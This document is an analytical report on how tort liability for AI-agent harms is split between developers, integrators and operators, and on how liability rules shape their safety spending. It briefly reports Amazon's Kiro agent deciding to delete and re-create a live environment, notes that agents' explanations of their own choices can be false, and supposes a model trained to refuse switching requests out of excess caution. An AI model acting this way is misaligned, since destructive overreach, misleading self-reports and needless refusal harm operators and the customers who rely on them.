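*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned automation that a person was supposed to supervise. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

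In August 2025, jurors found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5m to Benavides's estate and $23.1m to Angulo, which together are Tesla's share of about $129m in total losses. Florida applies several liability, so Tesla did not owe the remaining $86m or so, and the claimants could seek it only from McGee. McGee had settled separately, and few individuals could pay anything close to that amount.

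The jurors also awarded $200m in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not depend on the percentages of fault in the same way. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owed about $243m, nearly twice the total compensatory damages.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128m if the court counts only Tesla's share of those damages. Business groups filed a brief for Tesla, arguing among other things that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt non-standard safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending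 that summer, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

The jury that awarded $242 million against Tesla put two-thirds of the blame on the distracted driver but still held Tesla liable. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries, which goes a little far given that split. But an integrator whose agent depends on an attentive dispatcher should expect that the dispatcher's distraction won't fully excuse it either. The outcome on appeal could change this.

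### The alarm failure of 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but no jury divided the blame for it. It began in the Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy, whose control room relied on General Electric software to raise alarms. That afternoon the alarms stopped, and nobody in the control room realized it. Over the next two hours, lines sagged into overgrown trees and went out of service.

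The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act at almost the same moment. The Register (2004) reported that two processes gained permission to change the same data at once and corrupted it. The window for this lasted milliseconds. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug and could reproduce the failure only by slowing the system down and inserting delays.

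Investigators put most of the blame on the utility. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the joint US and Canadian task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, and that the utility "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". *IT Role Cited in Blackout* (Fonseca, 2004) reports that the task force also attributed the alarm failure to both faulty software and control room procedures. NERC similarly emphasized human responsibility, writing that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" when people were in charge of trimming it.

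No claim against GE appears to have reached judgment. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy installed GE's fixes and sped up its plans to move to another supplier. Customers and their insurers took claims against FirstEnergy's companies to Ohio's utility commission. In 2006 the commission ruled that the task force's report was not admissible, so the claimants would have had to prove the causes again.

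GE avoided liability most likely because FirstEnergy had little liability of its own to pass on. A tariff that limits what a utility owes its customers also indirectly protects the vendor. GE could also have pointed out that FirstEnergy had no procedure for noticing when its alarms had failed, and contract terms may have further limited any claim.

### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon's December 2025 outage shows what the dispute would look like if an AI agent were involved. Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one of Amazon's 39 regions, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places in mainland China. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and re-create the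 environment".

Amazon called the event "extremely limited" and blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that allowed too much. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes the company as attributing the event to "user error, not AI error".

Both accounts could be true. With tighter permissions the agent could not have deleted anything, and with better judgment it would not have tried. Each would be a factual cause, and the remaining question would be what percentage of responsibility to assign to each. Amazon did not need to divide responsibility because it had built the agent, set the permissions and run the service. If three separate companies had done these things, the developer would blame the permissions, as Amazon did, and the operator would blame the agent's choice.

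PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users decide which actions it may take. This also favors Amazon, because a safe default should lower a supplier's share of the fault. The default would help less if most customers turned it off and the supplier knew.

After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. American evidence rules generally stop claimants from using a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, but claimants could use it to show that the review was practical if Amazon disputed that.

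Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth, because Amazon never published its internal report and the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. In a lawsuit the parties would have to produce their records. For the switching agent, these would matter most:

| Record | What it could prove | Whose share it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs and outputs | Whether the model named the wrong breaker, or other software altered a correct answer | Developer or integrator |
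| The network map in use that night | Whether the agent was working from outdated labels | Distributor, or the integrator if it maintained the map |
| Permissions | Who let the agent operate that breaker, and whether it needed to | Distributor or integrator |
| History of the approval setting | Who turned it off, when, and what warning appeared on the screen | Distributor, or the integrator if there was no warning |
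| Past approvals and rejections | Whether a dispatcher would have caught the order | Distributor, if dispatchers usually did |

The agent's own explanation of its choice belongs lower on the list, since Reed and colleagues warn that such explanations can be false. Retesting the model provides better evidence, because engineers could give the same version the same inputs a thousand times and count the wrong answers. If the developer has retired that version, nobody can run the test, so a claimant's lawyer should demand within days of the blackout that the developer preserve it. A judge can penalize a company that destroys records it had a duty to keep, in serious cases by telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavorable.

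### California's AB 316

California does not let a defendant avoid a share of the loss by arguing that the AI agent acted on its own. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, which covers all three companies in the blackout.

California's law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and blame each other. A developer can therefore still argue that the user was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the model's behavior. The foreseeability argument may be difficult to separate from the banned defense that the harm was the model's doing. A developer that says "the model did something no test had predicted" is arguing foreseeability, but if it adds "and so it was the model's doing", it is probably using the banned defense. Courts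 have not yet settled the boundary between the two.

Elsewhere the defense would probably fail anyway. A program has no legal personality, so its decision is not the act of a third party that could break the chain of causation.

### Dividing the $10m

Only the $9m that the distributor owes for injuries and property damage can be divided by fault. The distributor bears the $1m of its own costs because they are economic loss. The table uses two invented sets of percentages. In the first, the distributor's managers ignored errors they had seen in trials, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the distributor, 25 percent to the integrator and 15 percent to the developer. In the second, the distributor was still grossly negligent, but the developer had hidden test results that showed the model confusing similar labels, and the shares are 30, 25 and 45 percent, in the same order.

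A solvent integrator can pay its $2.25m out of its $3m in assets. An insolvent one pays nothing, perhaps because other creditors have already taken its assets. The figures assume that contribution is available and that no cap or indemnity applies.

| Fault split and integrator's position | Injured people and property owners | Distributor | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15, solvent | $0 | $6.4m | $2.25m | $1.35m |
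| 60/25/15, insolvent, several liability | $2.25m | $6.4m | $0 | $1.35m |
| 60/25/15, insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $8.2m | $0 | $1.8m |
| 30/25/45, solvent | $0 | $3.7m | $2.25m | $4.05m |
| 30/25/45, insolvent, several liability | $2.25m | $3.7m | $0 | $4.05m |
| 30/25/45, insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $4.6m | $0 | $5.4m |

The rows for joint liability divide the missing $2.25m between the two remaining companies in proportion to their fault, as many states do. In states that do not, the company that paid the claimants may have to cover all of it. Even in its best case, the developer pays $1.35m, 4.5 times the most it could owe under its contract.

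These figures also assume that the distributor was grossly negligent. If it was not, the victims have to sue the suppliers. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), Florida's supreme court reduced a defendant's liability by the share of fault of a driver whom the injured passenger could not sue because he was her husband. Applied to the first split, that rule would leave the victims to bear 60 percent of the $9m and collect $3.6m from the two suppliers, or $1.35m if the integrator was insolvent. In a state with full joint liability, the developer could owe the victims the entire $9m for the same 15 percent of the fault, with no claim against the distributor, because the distributor was never liable to the victims.

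## How liability rules change the safety effort of developers and operators

The way jurors divide the loss from a blackout helps prevent the next one only if companies expect that division and spend more on safety as a result. Economists have modeled this spending decision since the early 1970s, usually with two parties who can each reduce the same risk.

### A risk that two companies can reduce

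*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model, in which one party spends x on care and the other spends y. An accident causes harm h, and its probability, p(x, y), falls as either party spends more. The best outcome for society minimizes x + y + p(x, y)h, the total spending on care plus the expected loss from accidents. The formula omits compensation because it only moves the loss between people.

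Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a pedestrian. In the hypothetical blackout, the two parties that can take care are both companies, and most of the victims are customers who can do little to prevent the harm. The formula still works, but it now matters who compensates the customers.

This example treats the integrator and the developer as one supplier to keep the case to two parties. Suppose the $100m blackout has a 4 percent chance each year, which makes the average loss $4m a year. The supplier can test the agent thoroughly for $0.4m a year, and the distributor can pay dispatchers to supervise it for $0.7m a year. Each precaution halves the remaining chance of a blackout.

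| Precautions | Yearly chance | Average yearly loss | Cost of precautions | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $4.0m | $0 | $4.0m |
| Testing only | 2% | $2.0m | $0.4m | $2.4m |
| Supervision only | 2% | $2.0m | $0.7m | $2.7m |
| Both | 1% | $1.0m | $1.1m | $2.1m |

Supervision is worth adding even after testing, because it costs $0.7m and saves another $1m. That depends on dispatchers catching errors that testing misses. If they mostly caught the same errors, and cut the chance of an outage only from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, supervision would save $0.5m, less than its cost, and testing alone would be best.

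### Strict liability for one company or both

Suppose first that the distributor must pay for every blackout, whether or not it was careless, and that the two companies make no deal about safety. The supplier pays nothing after a blackout, so it does not test. Without supervision, the distributor's average loss is $4m. Supervision costs $0.7m and reduces that loss to $2m, so the distributor supervises, at a total cost of $2.7m.

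If the supplier must pay for all losses instead, it tests, because $0.4m of testing saves it $2m. The distributor has no reason to supervise an agent whose mistakes cost it nothing. The total cost is $2.4m, which is lower than $2.7m only because testing is cheaper than supervision in this example. Swapping the two costs would reverse the ranking.

Splitting every loss 50/50 also gives $2.4m, because only the supplier takes its precaution. The supplier tests regardless of what the distributor does, since testing saves it at least $0.5m. Once the supplier has tested, supervision would cut the average loss from $2m to $1m. The distributor would get only half of that saving, $0.5m, so it will not spend $0.7m on supervision.

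No other fixed split would produce both precautions either. If the supplier tests, the distributor must bear at least 70 percent of the loss for supervision to pay for itself. Testing pays for itself only if the supplier bears at least 40 percent, assuming the distributor supervises, so the required shares add up to 110 percent. If supervision cost $0.45m, they would add up to 85 percent, and an even split would produce both precautions.

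### Coase and the contract price

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when people can bargain easily, they will reach the cheapest overall outcome whoever the law makes liable. One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighboring farmer's crops. When a fence costs less than the crops, the rancher builds it if he is liable, and the farmer pays for it otherwise.

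The same reasoning applies to the agent. When the distributor is fully liable and already supervising, testing would save it $1m a year and cost the supplier $0.4m. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, so the distributor buys the testing and the total cost falls from $2.7m to $2.1m. When the supplier is fully liable, it can offer the distributor a discount of between $0.7m and $1m for supervising, which also brings the total cost to $2.1m.

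A price change can therefore offset a shift in liability. Suppose a new law moved the whole loss from the distributor to the supplier, and both companies took care before and after. The loss that occurs despite their care averages $1m a year, so the supplier would raise its price by about that much. The distributor, which used to pay $2m for the agent and bear an average loss of $1m, would pay about $3m and bear no loss, and safety would not change.

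*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gets the same result from a formal model of a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. If a regulator splits existing liability between the supplier and the businesses, safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same, and the supplier's fees rise. The result assumes that the companies negotiate over the businesses' own safety spending as well as the fee, and it covers only the division of existing liability. Adding new liability can raise safety spending, but it can also shrink the profits that pay for it.

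The main obstacle to such a deal over the agent is proving that the supplier did the testing. A supplier that takes $0.7m for testing and skips the tests keeps the money, and the distributor may not find out until there is an outage. A distributor that cannot check the work should refuse to pay for it, and the total then returns to $2.7m.

A contract can make testing verifiable, for example by requiring an independent engineer to run an agreed set of simulated switching orders and report the results. The test has to draw on what both sides know, so the distributor could supply its network map and the supplier could share its list of known weaknesses.

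### Negligence and the level of due care

Under a negligence rule, a company is liable if it takes less than due care, the level of care that a court requires. Suppose courts correctly require testing from the supplier and supervision from the distributor, and a careless company must pay the full $100m.

If the distributor supervises, a supplier that skips testing faces a 2 percent chance of paying $100m, or $2m a year on average. The supplier therefore spends $0.4m on testing and owes nothing. If the supplier tests, a distributor that skips supervision would also pay $2m a year on average, so it spends $0.7m on supervision. Together the companies bear $1.1m of the $2.1m total annual cost. Customers bear the other $1m because neither company was careless.

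Negligence succeeds where the fixed split failed because each company faces the entire loss if it alone is careless. Their potential liabilities add up to 200 percent of the loss, but neither pays while both meet the standard of care.

Courts can get the same result with less information, since Shavell shows that they only need to set due care correctly for at least one party. For example, they could make the supplier strictly liable unless the distributor failed to supervise. The distributor would then supervise to avoid an average bill of $2m, and the supplier would test to cut its own average bill from $2m to $1m.

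| Rule | Testing | Supervision | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor pays everything, testing not verifiable | No | Yes | $2.7m |
| Distributor pays everything and buys verifiable testing | Yes | Yes | $2.1m |
| Supplier pays everything, no bargain | Yes | No | $2.4m |
| Fixed 50/50 split | Yes | No | $2.4m |
| Negligence, due care correct for both | Yes | Yes | $2.1m |
| Supplier pays everything unless the distributor failed to supervise | Yes | Yes | $2.1m |
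| Distributor bears $10m, supplier nothing | No | No | $4.0m |

The negligence result could fail for several reasons, the most important being that American courts usually exclude lost business from damages. That leaves $9m of injuries and property damage. The supplier of an untested agent would then owe an average of $0.18m a year, so the supplier would save money by skipping the $0.4m of testing. Damages would have to reach $20m before testing paid for itself and $35m before supervision did.

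Courts can also set the standard wrongly. If they never expect the supplier to test, it won't, and the total is $2.7m. If they expect too much, companies may waste money to avoid liability. Suppose a court would require a second dispatcher, who costs $0.6m and cuts the chance of an outage from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The distributor would spend $0.6m to prevent an average of $0.2m in harm, because otherwise it would owe an average of $1m in damages.

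Negligence also fails to control how widely companies use a risky product. Suppose the distributor could extend the agent to a second, identical district, where it would gain $1.5m a year before paying $1.1m for testing and supervision. The companies would proceed because they would gain $0.4m, but customers there would bear an average loss of $1m. Strict liability would stop the project. Shavell adds that negligence has the same weakness for anything courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. A court can ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but it can hardly decide whether the developer should have spent three more years inventing a more reliable kind of model.

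Legal costs could change the ranking. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, full strict liability for the supplier with no bargain would cost $2.4m plus $2m for lawyers and courts, more than the $4.0m cost of no precautions and no lawsuits. Large claims probably cost less to litigate per dollar than small ones, but the Texas storm litigation had cost hundreds of millions before any trial. A negligence rule should produce fewer payments, though each dispute costs more because the parties argue about due care.

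### When customers bear most of the loss

Existing law is closest to the last row of the table, because utility tariffs and court rulings leave most outage losses with customers. A grossly negligent distributor bears about $10m of the $100m loss. Without precautions, its average cost is $0.4m a year. Supervision would reduce that by $0.2m but cost $0.7m.

Even if supervision also protected the distributor from a finding of gross negligence, and so reduced its share to $1m, the distributor's average cost would fall from $0.4m to $0.02m. That saving of $0.38m is much less than the price of supervision. Buying testing from the supplier for $0.4m would not save the distributor money either, so neither company acts and the total cost is $4.0m.

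Bargaining between the two companies cannot fix this, because together they bear only a tenth of the loss. The 200,000 customers could in principle pay for both precautions at $5.50 a year per customer, and each would save $13.50 on average. But a customer would get nothing by paying alone, and would benefit from the others' payments without contributing. The utility commission is better placed to collect the money through rates and require the precautions.

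*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that AI users in general spend less on checking AI systems when they can leave more of the social loss to others. One company's checking also produces tools, legal precedent and safety knowledge that others can use without paying. A distributor that found and published the label confusion would protect every other utility using the model but receive none of their savings.

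The zero-effort result assumes that the distributor considers only the $10m. A blackout could also bring regulatory fines, lost contracts and embarrassment. With no testing, supervision would pay for itself if these added $25m, bringing the distributor's total cost of a blackout to $35m. That is plausible for a utility facing a hostile regulator, but much less so for one whose regulator lets it pass the costs on to customers. Evidence from other industries and from insurers is needed to tell whether companies behave this way in practice.

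Shavell explains that courts can multiply damages to make up for the times when injurers escape liability. If victims could prove their case after only one blackout in four, damages of $400m would bring the average liability back to the full $100m per blackout, but few suppliers could pay that much.

### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell formalized the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A judgment-proof company, which cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, is too careless and has too much reason to take on risky work.

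Full strict liability led to a total cost of $2.4m a year when the supplier could pay. If the supplier is only the integrator, with $3m in assets, its expected liability for an untested agent is 4 percent of $3m, or $0.12m a year. Testing would reduce that by $0.06m but cost $0.4m, so the integrator does not test. The distributor owes nothing under this rule, so it does not supervise, and the total cost returns to $4.0m. Testing would be worthwhile for the supplier only if it had at least $20m in assets.

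The problem also affects which suppliers win business. A careful, solvent supplier has to charge at least $2.4m a year to cover testing and average damages of $2m, while the $3m integrator needs only $0.12m to cover its own average loss. A distributor that owes nothing for blackouts would choose the cheaper offer, so a strict rule for suppliers could drive out the ones that can pay damages.

Shavell lists several remedies, including minimum assets, direct safety regulation and vicarious liability, which makes a solvent company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it partly controls. Insurance can help if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. An insurer that covered the full $100m and charged $4m for an untested agent and $2m for a tested one would give even the smallest integrator a good reason to test. If the insurer cannot see the testing, it will usually offer only partial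 cover, and the incentive to test is weaker.

Another remedy is to make the manufacturer pay the damages that the user can't. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products such as guns and cars, which can hurt people who neither made nor bought them. In their model, manufacturers compete on price and safety, and buyers can see how safe each product is. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, it is best to make only them liable, because they will then use the product carefully and pay more for a safer one, which manufacturers will supply.

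Hay and Spier find that when users cannot pay in full, they should pay what they can and the manufacturer should cover the rest. Suppose the distributor were liable for all $100m but could pay only $30m. Supervision would cost it $0.7m a year and save it only $0.6m, so it would do nothing. If the supplier had to cover the other $70m, testing would save the supplier $1.4m, so it would test even if the distributor could not verify the work. The distributor still would not supervise, and the total would be $2.4m. This matches Hay and Spier's finding that the rule leads to a well-designed product but users who take too little care.

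A shortfall rule can backfire by driving away safe users when everyone is charged the same price. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. One percent of users cause $300 of harm each and cannot pay for it, and the rest cause none. Spreading the cost of the harm over all sales raises the price to $13. The safe users value the product at $12.99, so they stop buying, and the price for the dangerous users rises to $310. Similarly, a supplier that charged every utility the same price could lose the careful ones. A supplier of switching agents has some protection because it can read the logs and charge more for unsupervised use.

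The shortfall in an American blackout comes mainly from tariffs and court rulings, while in Hay and Spier's model it comes from users' lack of money. The effect on care is similar, but making the supplier pay for losses that a tariff deliberately leaves with customers would be a bigger legal change. Hay and Spier also leave open how far up a chain of suppliers responsibility should go, asking whether the fertilizer maker, the fuel seller and the truck rental company should all be held responsible for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

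### If the operator cannot see how reliable the model is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, drop the assumption that buyers can see how safe a product is. In their model, an AI system advises an operator who must decide whether to take an action that could harm outsiders. The advice is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it is unreliable. The developer can spend money to make the system reliable more often, but the operator cannot observe that spending. The operator can pay to check the advice, but a check catches unreliable advice only some of the time.

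If the operator is liable, it checks when checking is worth the cost and takes the risk only when it should. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it cannot charge more for an improvement the operator cannot see and pays nothing when things go wrong. This is the $2.7m case. If the operator can observe reliability, operator liability gives the best possible outcome, as in the version with verifiable testing.

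If the developer is liable, it invests in safety, but the operator no longer checks the AI's advice the right amount. An operator that does not care about damage to its reputation follows favorable advice without checking it. One that cares a great deal may check too often, or may refuse to use the AI because it knows it would not check and fears the embarrassment of a mistake.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better only when human checking is worthwhile, and that developer liability is always better above a certain level of reliability. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves. In their numerical example, the switch comes when the AI is reliable about 65 percent of the time before the developer improves it, which means its advice is correct a little more than 80 percent of the time.

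The level of reliability at which checking an agent's orders stops being worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss and the cost of checking. If a check could prevent a $100m blackout, it may be worth making even when the agent makes only one mistake in 10,000 orders. In the blackout example, supervision saves more than it costs even after testing, so there is still a case for keeping liability on the distributor.

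A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the operator checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule further narrows the case for operator liability, since the operator checks and the developer still has a reason to invest. But operators may check too much, because checking now frees them from liability. A dispatcher might approve orders one by one to create a record, without really looking at them. Courts must also establish that the operator checked and sometimes what the operator found.

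Better human checking by operators can also lead a developer to cut its spending on reliability by more than it should, because it expects to pay for fewer errors. This analysis assumes that the liable party can pay. Making a developer liable would have much less effect if it could not.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards. In its setup, a developer builds a general model to some level of safety, and a specialist, similar to the integrator, then improves it for a particular use. Each step costs more the further it is taken, and a safer product earns more revenue. The two agree on how to share that revenue before either starts work.

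The simplest version of their model, with a revenue share fixed at half each, gives these results:

| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

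A standard of 0.49 lets the developer stop work, because the specialist now has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The developer keeps its half of the revenue and saves its costs, while the product ends up slightly below the 0.50 it would have reached without the standard. Any standard between about 0.38 and 0.50 has the same effect, so a badly chosen one could cut safety by roughly a quarter.

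Standards for both companies make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. The companies could not have agreed to this on their own, because the specialist works last and, once the developer had reached 0.5, would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. The standard makes the specialist's promise to reach 1 credible.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, given the cost pattern they assume, some weak standard will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue. A standard cannot backfire if it is at or above the level the companies would reach without regulation, but that level is hard for a regulator to know. They study regulation with strict penalties, but courts could create a similar problem by setting an easy standard of care for integrators and none for developers.

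### Competing businesses and a shared supplier

Tsoy uses a different model and does not find this backfire. One provider sells access to its AI model to at least two competing businesses. Only the businesses face fines or lost reputation when accidents happen. Accidents become rarer as either side adds safety training data. The provider's data helps every business, but less than the business's own data does. The provider invests first, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then do their own safety training and compete for customers.

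The provider invests in safety even without liability, because a safer model is worth more to the businesses and earns a higher fee. The businesses can see what the provider has done, unlike the operators in De Chiara and colleagues' model. But the provider receives only part of the extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The businesses generally do more safety training than would maximize the industry's profits, because each is trying to get ahead of its rivals.

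The provider's shortfall in safety work does not always make the product less safe. As long as the businesses do some safety training of their own, they make up the difference, but each of them repeats work the provider could have done once. The provider also gains more from safety work when it serves more businesses. If 20 utilities used the same model, a $0.4m program to fix confusion between similar labels would cost $20,000 per utility, while tests on one utility's network would help only that utility.

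Tsoy attributes the absence of backfire to including competition and bargaining, and to a different pattern of costs. Timing seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue shares are already fixed when the developer chooses its effort, so it can do less and keep its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, and if it cut its effort, the businesses would face higher costs and the provider would get a lower fee. A weak standard for the businesses therefore changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment. However, a very strict standard could make businesses give up the AI or drive the provider out of the market.

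The result could fail if a long contract fixed fees in advance, or if businesses could not judge the provider's safety work. Adding rival providers would lower fees but not safety investment, according to Tsoy, while freely available models would generally reduce safety investment because no provider would be investing on behalf of all the businesses.

The model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving wrong advice about cancellations, and it assumes that their cost is small compared with the businesses' profits. A $100m blackout would not meet that assumption and could bankrupt the integrator before a higher or lower fee could influence its behavior.

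## Evidence from other industries and from insurers

Economic models of liability reach different conclusions depending on whether companies can bargain, pay and check each other's work. Researchers have measured how companies and their customers behaved when liability shifted in medicine, aviation and electricity. None of these studies concerns AI, and there seems to be no comparable study of software vendors, probably because contracts have always protected most of them from liability.

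### Suppliers that stopped selling

DuPont won every jaw implant case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40m. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits.

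DuPont refused to sell materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying the makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of material suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honor them.

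Galasso and Luo measured the effect on implant makers using 46,645 US medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the original failures had occurred. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell 36 percent below the predicted level, to about 1 patent a year in each narrow category instead of 1.5. US companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. That suggests the shortage of materials mattered more than patients' fear of implants. Patenting by the material suppliers did not fall, even at DuPont.

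In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for medical implants from liability, provided they took no part in designing, testing or making the implants and their materials were not defective. Within four or five years, US implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other medical devices. This is weaker evidence of the law's effect, because implant makers were also finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

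Patents measure invention but not safety, and although Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have provided benefits worth at least $4.1bn a year, they do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits against device makers themselves had a different effect. Companies introduced fewer new devices in the affected category, but their patenting did not slow and they appear to have developed safer products.

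Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when they sell to many industries, when their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and when harm is hard to predict. They mention AI as a likely example. The developer in the hypothetical blackout fits this description well, since it earns $0.3m a year from an integrator with $3m in assets. Liability for all $9m of injuries and property damage would cost the developer an average of $0.36m a year without precautions, more than its fee, but only $0.09m with testing and supervision.

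A developer could therefore keep selling to careful customers if it can tell them from careless ones, but otherwise it may refuse them all. Google's ban on high-risk activities suggests that a large developer can give up this business without losing much. Implant makers often had no other source of material, but an integrator could usually switch to another developer or run a freely available model on its own computers. That would limit the damage to innovation, but the replacement might be less well tested, and there might be nobody behind it who could pay damages.

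### Owners who lost the right to sue

Makers of small aircraft used to face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims against them once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. The manufacturers could not redesign those planes, so any change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) studied a law that stopped owners from suing manufacturers over planes past an age limit. Using a sample of 20,000 planes from the US registry for 1982 to 2003, they compared planes on either side of the limit, before and after the law, and allowed for differences between aircraft models. An accident became about 11 percent less likely once the owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. The published version put the fall at 13.6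 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987.

| Behavior | Estimated change after the right to sue ended |
|---|---|
| Share of planes in active use | About 5% lower |
| Hours flown at night | 67% lower, from a small base |
| Inspection within the past year | 14.5% higher |
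| Share of listed safety measures taken | About 10% higher |

The last two rows come from accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone. Planes that crash are probably less well maintained than average, but bad weather affects careful and careless owners more evenly.

Some of the results are shaky. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes found a similar fall in accidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The whole improvement also came from minor accidents, which almost vanished according to the estimates. Helland and Tabarrok consider a drop that large hard to believe.

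Liability can also make users less safe by raising the price of new products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new small planes by 90 percent and that the aging fleet's accident rate was then 25 to 35 percent higher. Recession and high fuel prices also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so it is uncertain how much of the decline liability caused.

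These findings are a poor argument for shielding AI developers from outage claims. A pilot who skips an inspection may die in the crash, while a distributor that skips supervision leaves most of the loss with its customers. Customers who could not sue the developer would have a reason to be careful, but they cannot supervise the agent. A developer also keeps changing its model, so a shield could reduce the effort it puts into the next version. The aircraft law fits better where an integrator keeps using an old version after the developer has offered a safer one.

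### Utilities that turned off the power

California provides the closest evidence on how operators respond to liability. Until 2017, its electricity companies expected to raise rates to cover the uninsured cost of fires started by their power lines. That December, the state regulator refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric do this for fires in 2007 because the company had not been careful enough. After that decision, shareholders of the state's electricity companies could expect to pay such costs.

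Malloy's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Public Economics* (2023), examined how often utilities deliberately cut power to prevent fires. It mainly compared San Diego Gas & Electric's high-risk and low-risk circuits from 2013 to 2020, adjusting for daily weather. After the decision, the chance of a shutoff on a given day rose by 5.6 percentage points more on the high-risk circuits. Shutoffs had previously been very rare.

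Malloy also studied how changes in wind direction affected shutoffs at the state's three largest private utilities. When the wind blew from the power lines toward buildings that would cost 10 percent (about $680m) more to replace, the probability of a shutoff at least doubled. The utilities were responding to how much they might have to pay, as the standard economic model predicts.

The utilities' choice of precaution was less encouraging. They owed money for fires but little or nothing for outages, so cutting the power protected them while harming their customers. Shutoffs increased most in neighborhoods with the highest share of people who depend on electricity for medical equipment. Malloy estimates a net short-term loss to society of $17m if customers value electricity at its retail price of $0.22 per kilowatt-hour, and $7bn if they value it at $76.11. These estimates exclude any longer-term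 benefit if liability also led utilities to bury or rebuild their lines.

A similar distortion could affect AI. A distributor that is liable for injuries but not for lost business might set its agent to disconnect a district at the slightest sign of danger. A developer might train its model to refuse switching requests, leaving dispatchers without help in a storm. Neither company would pay for most of the harm its excess caution caused.

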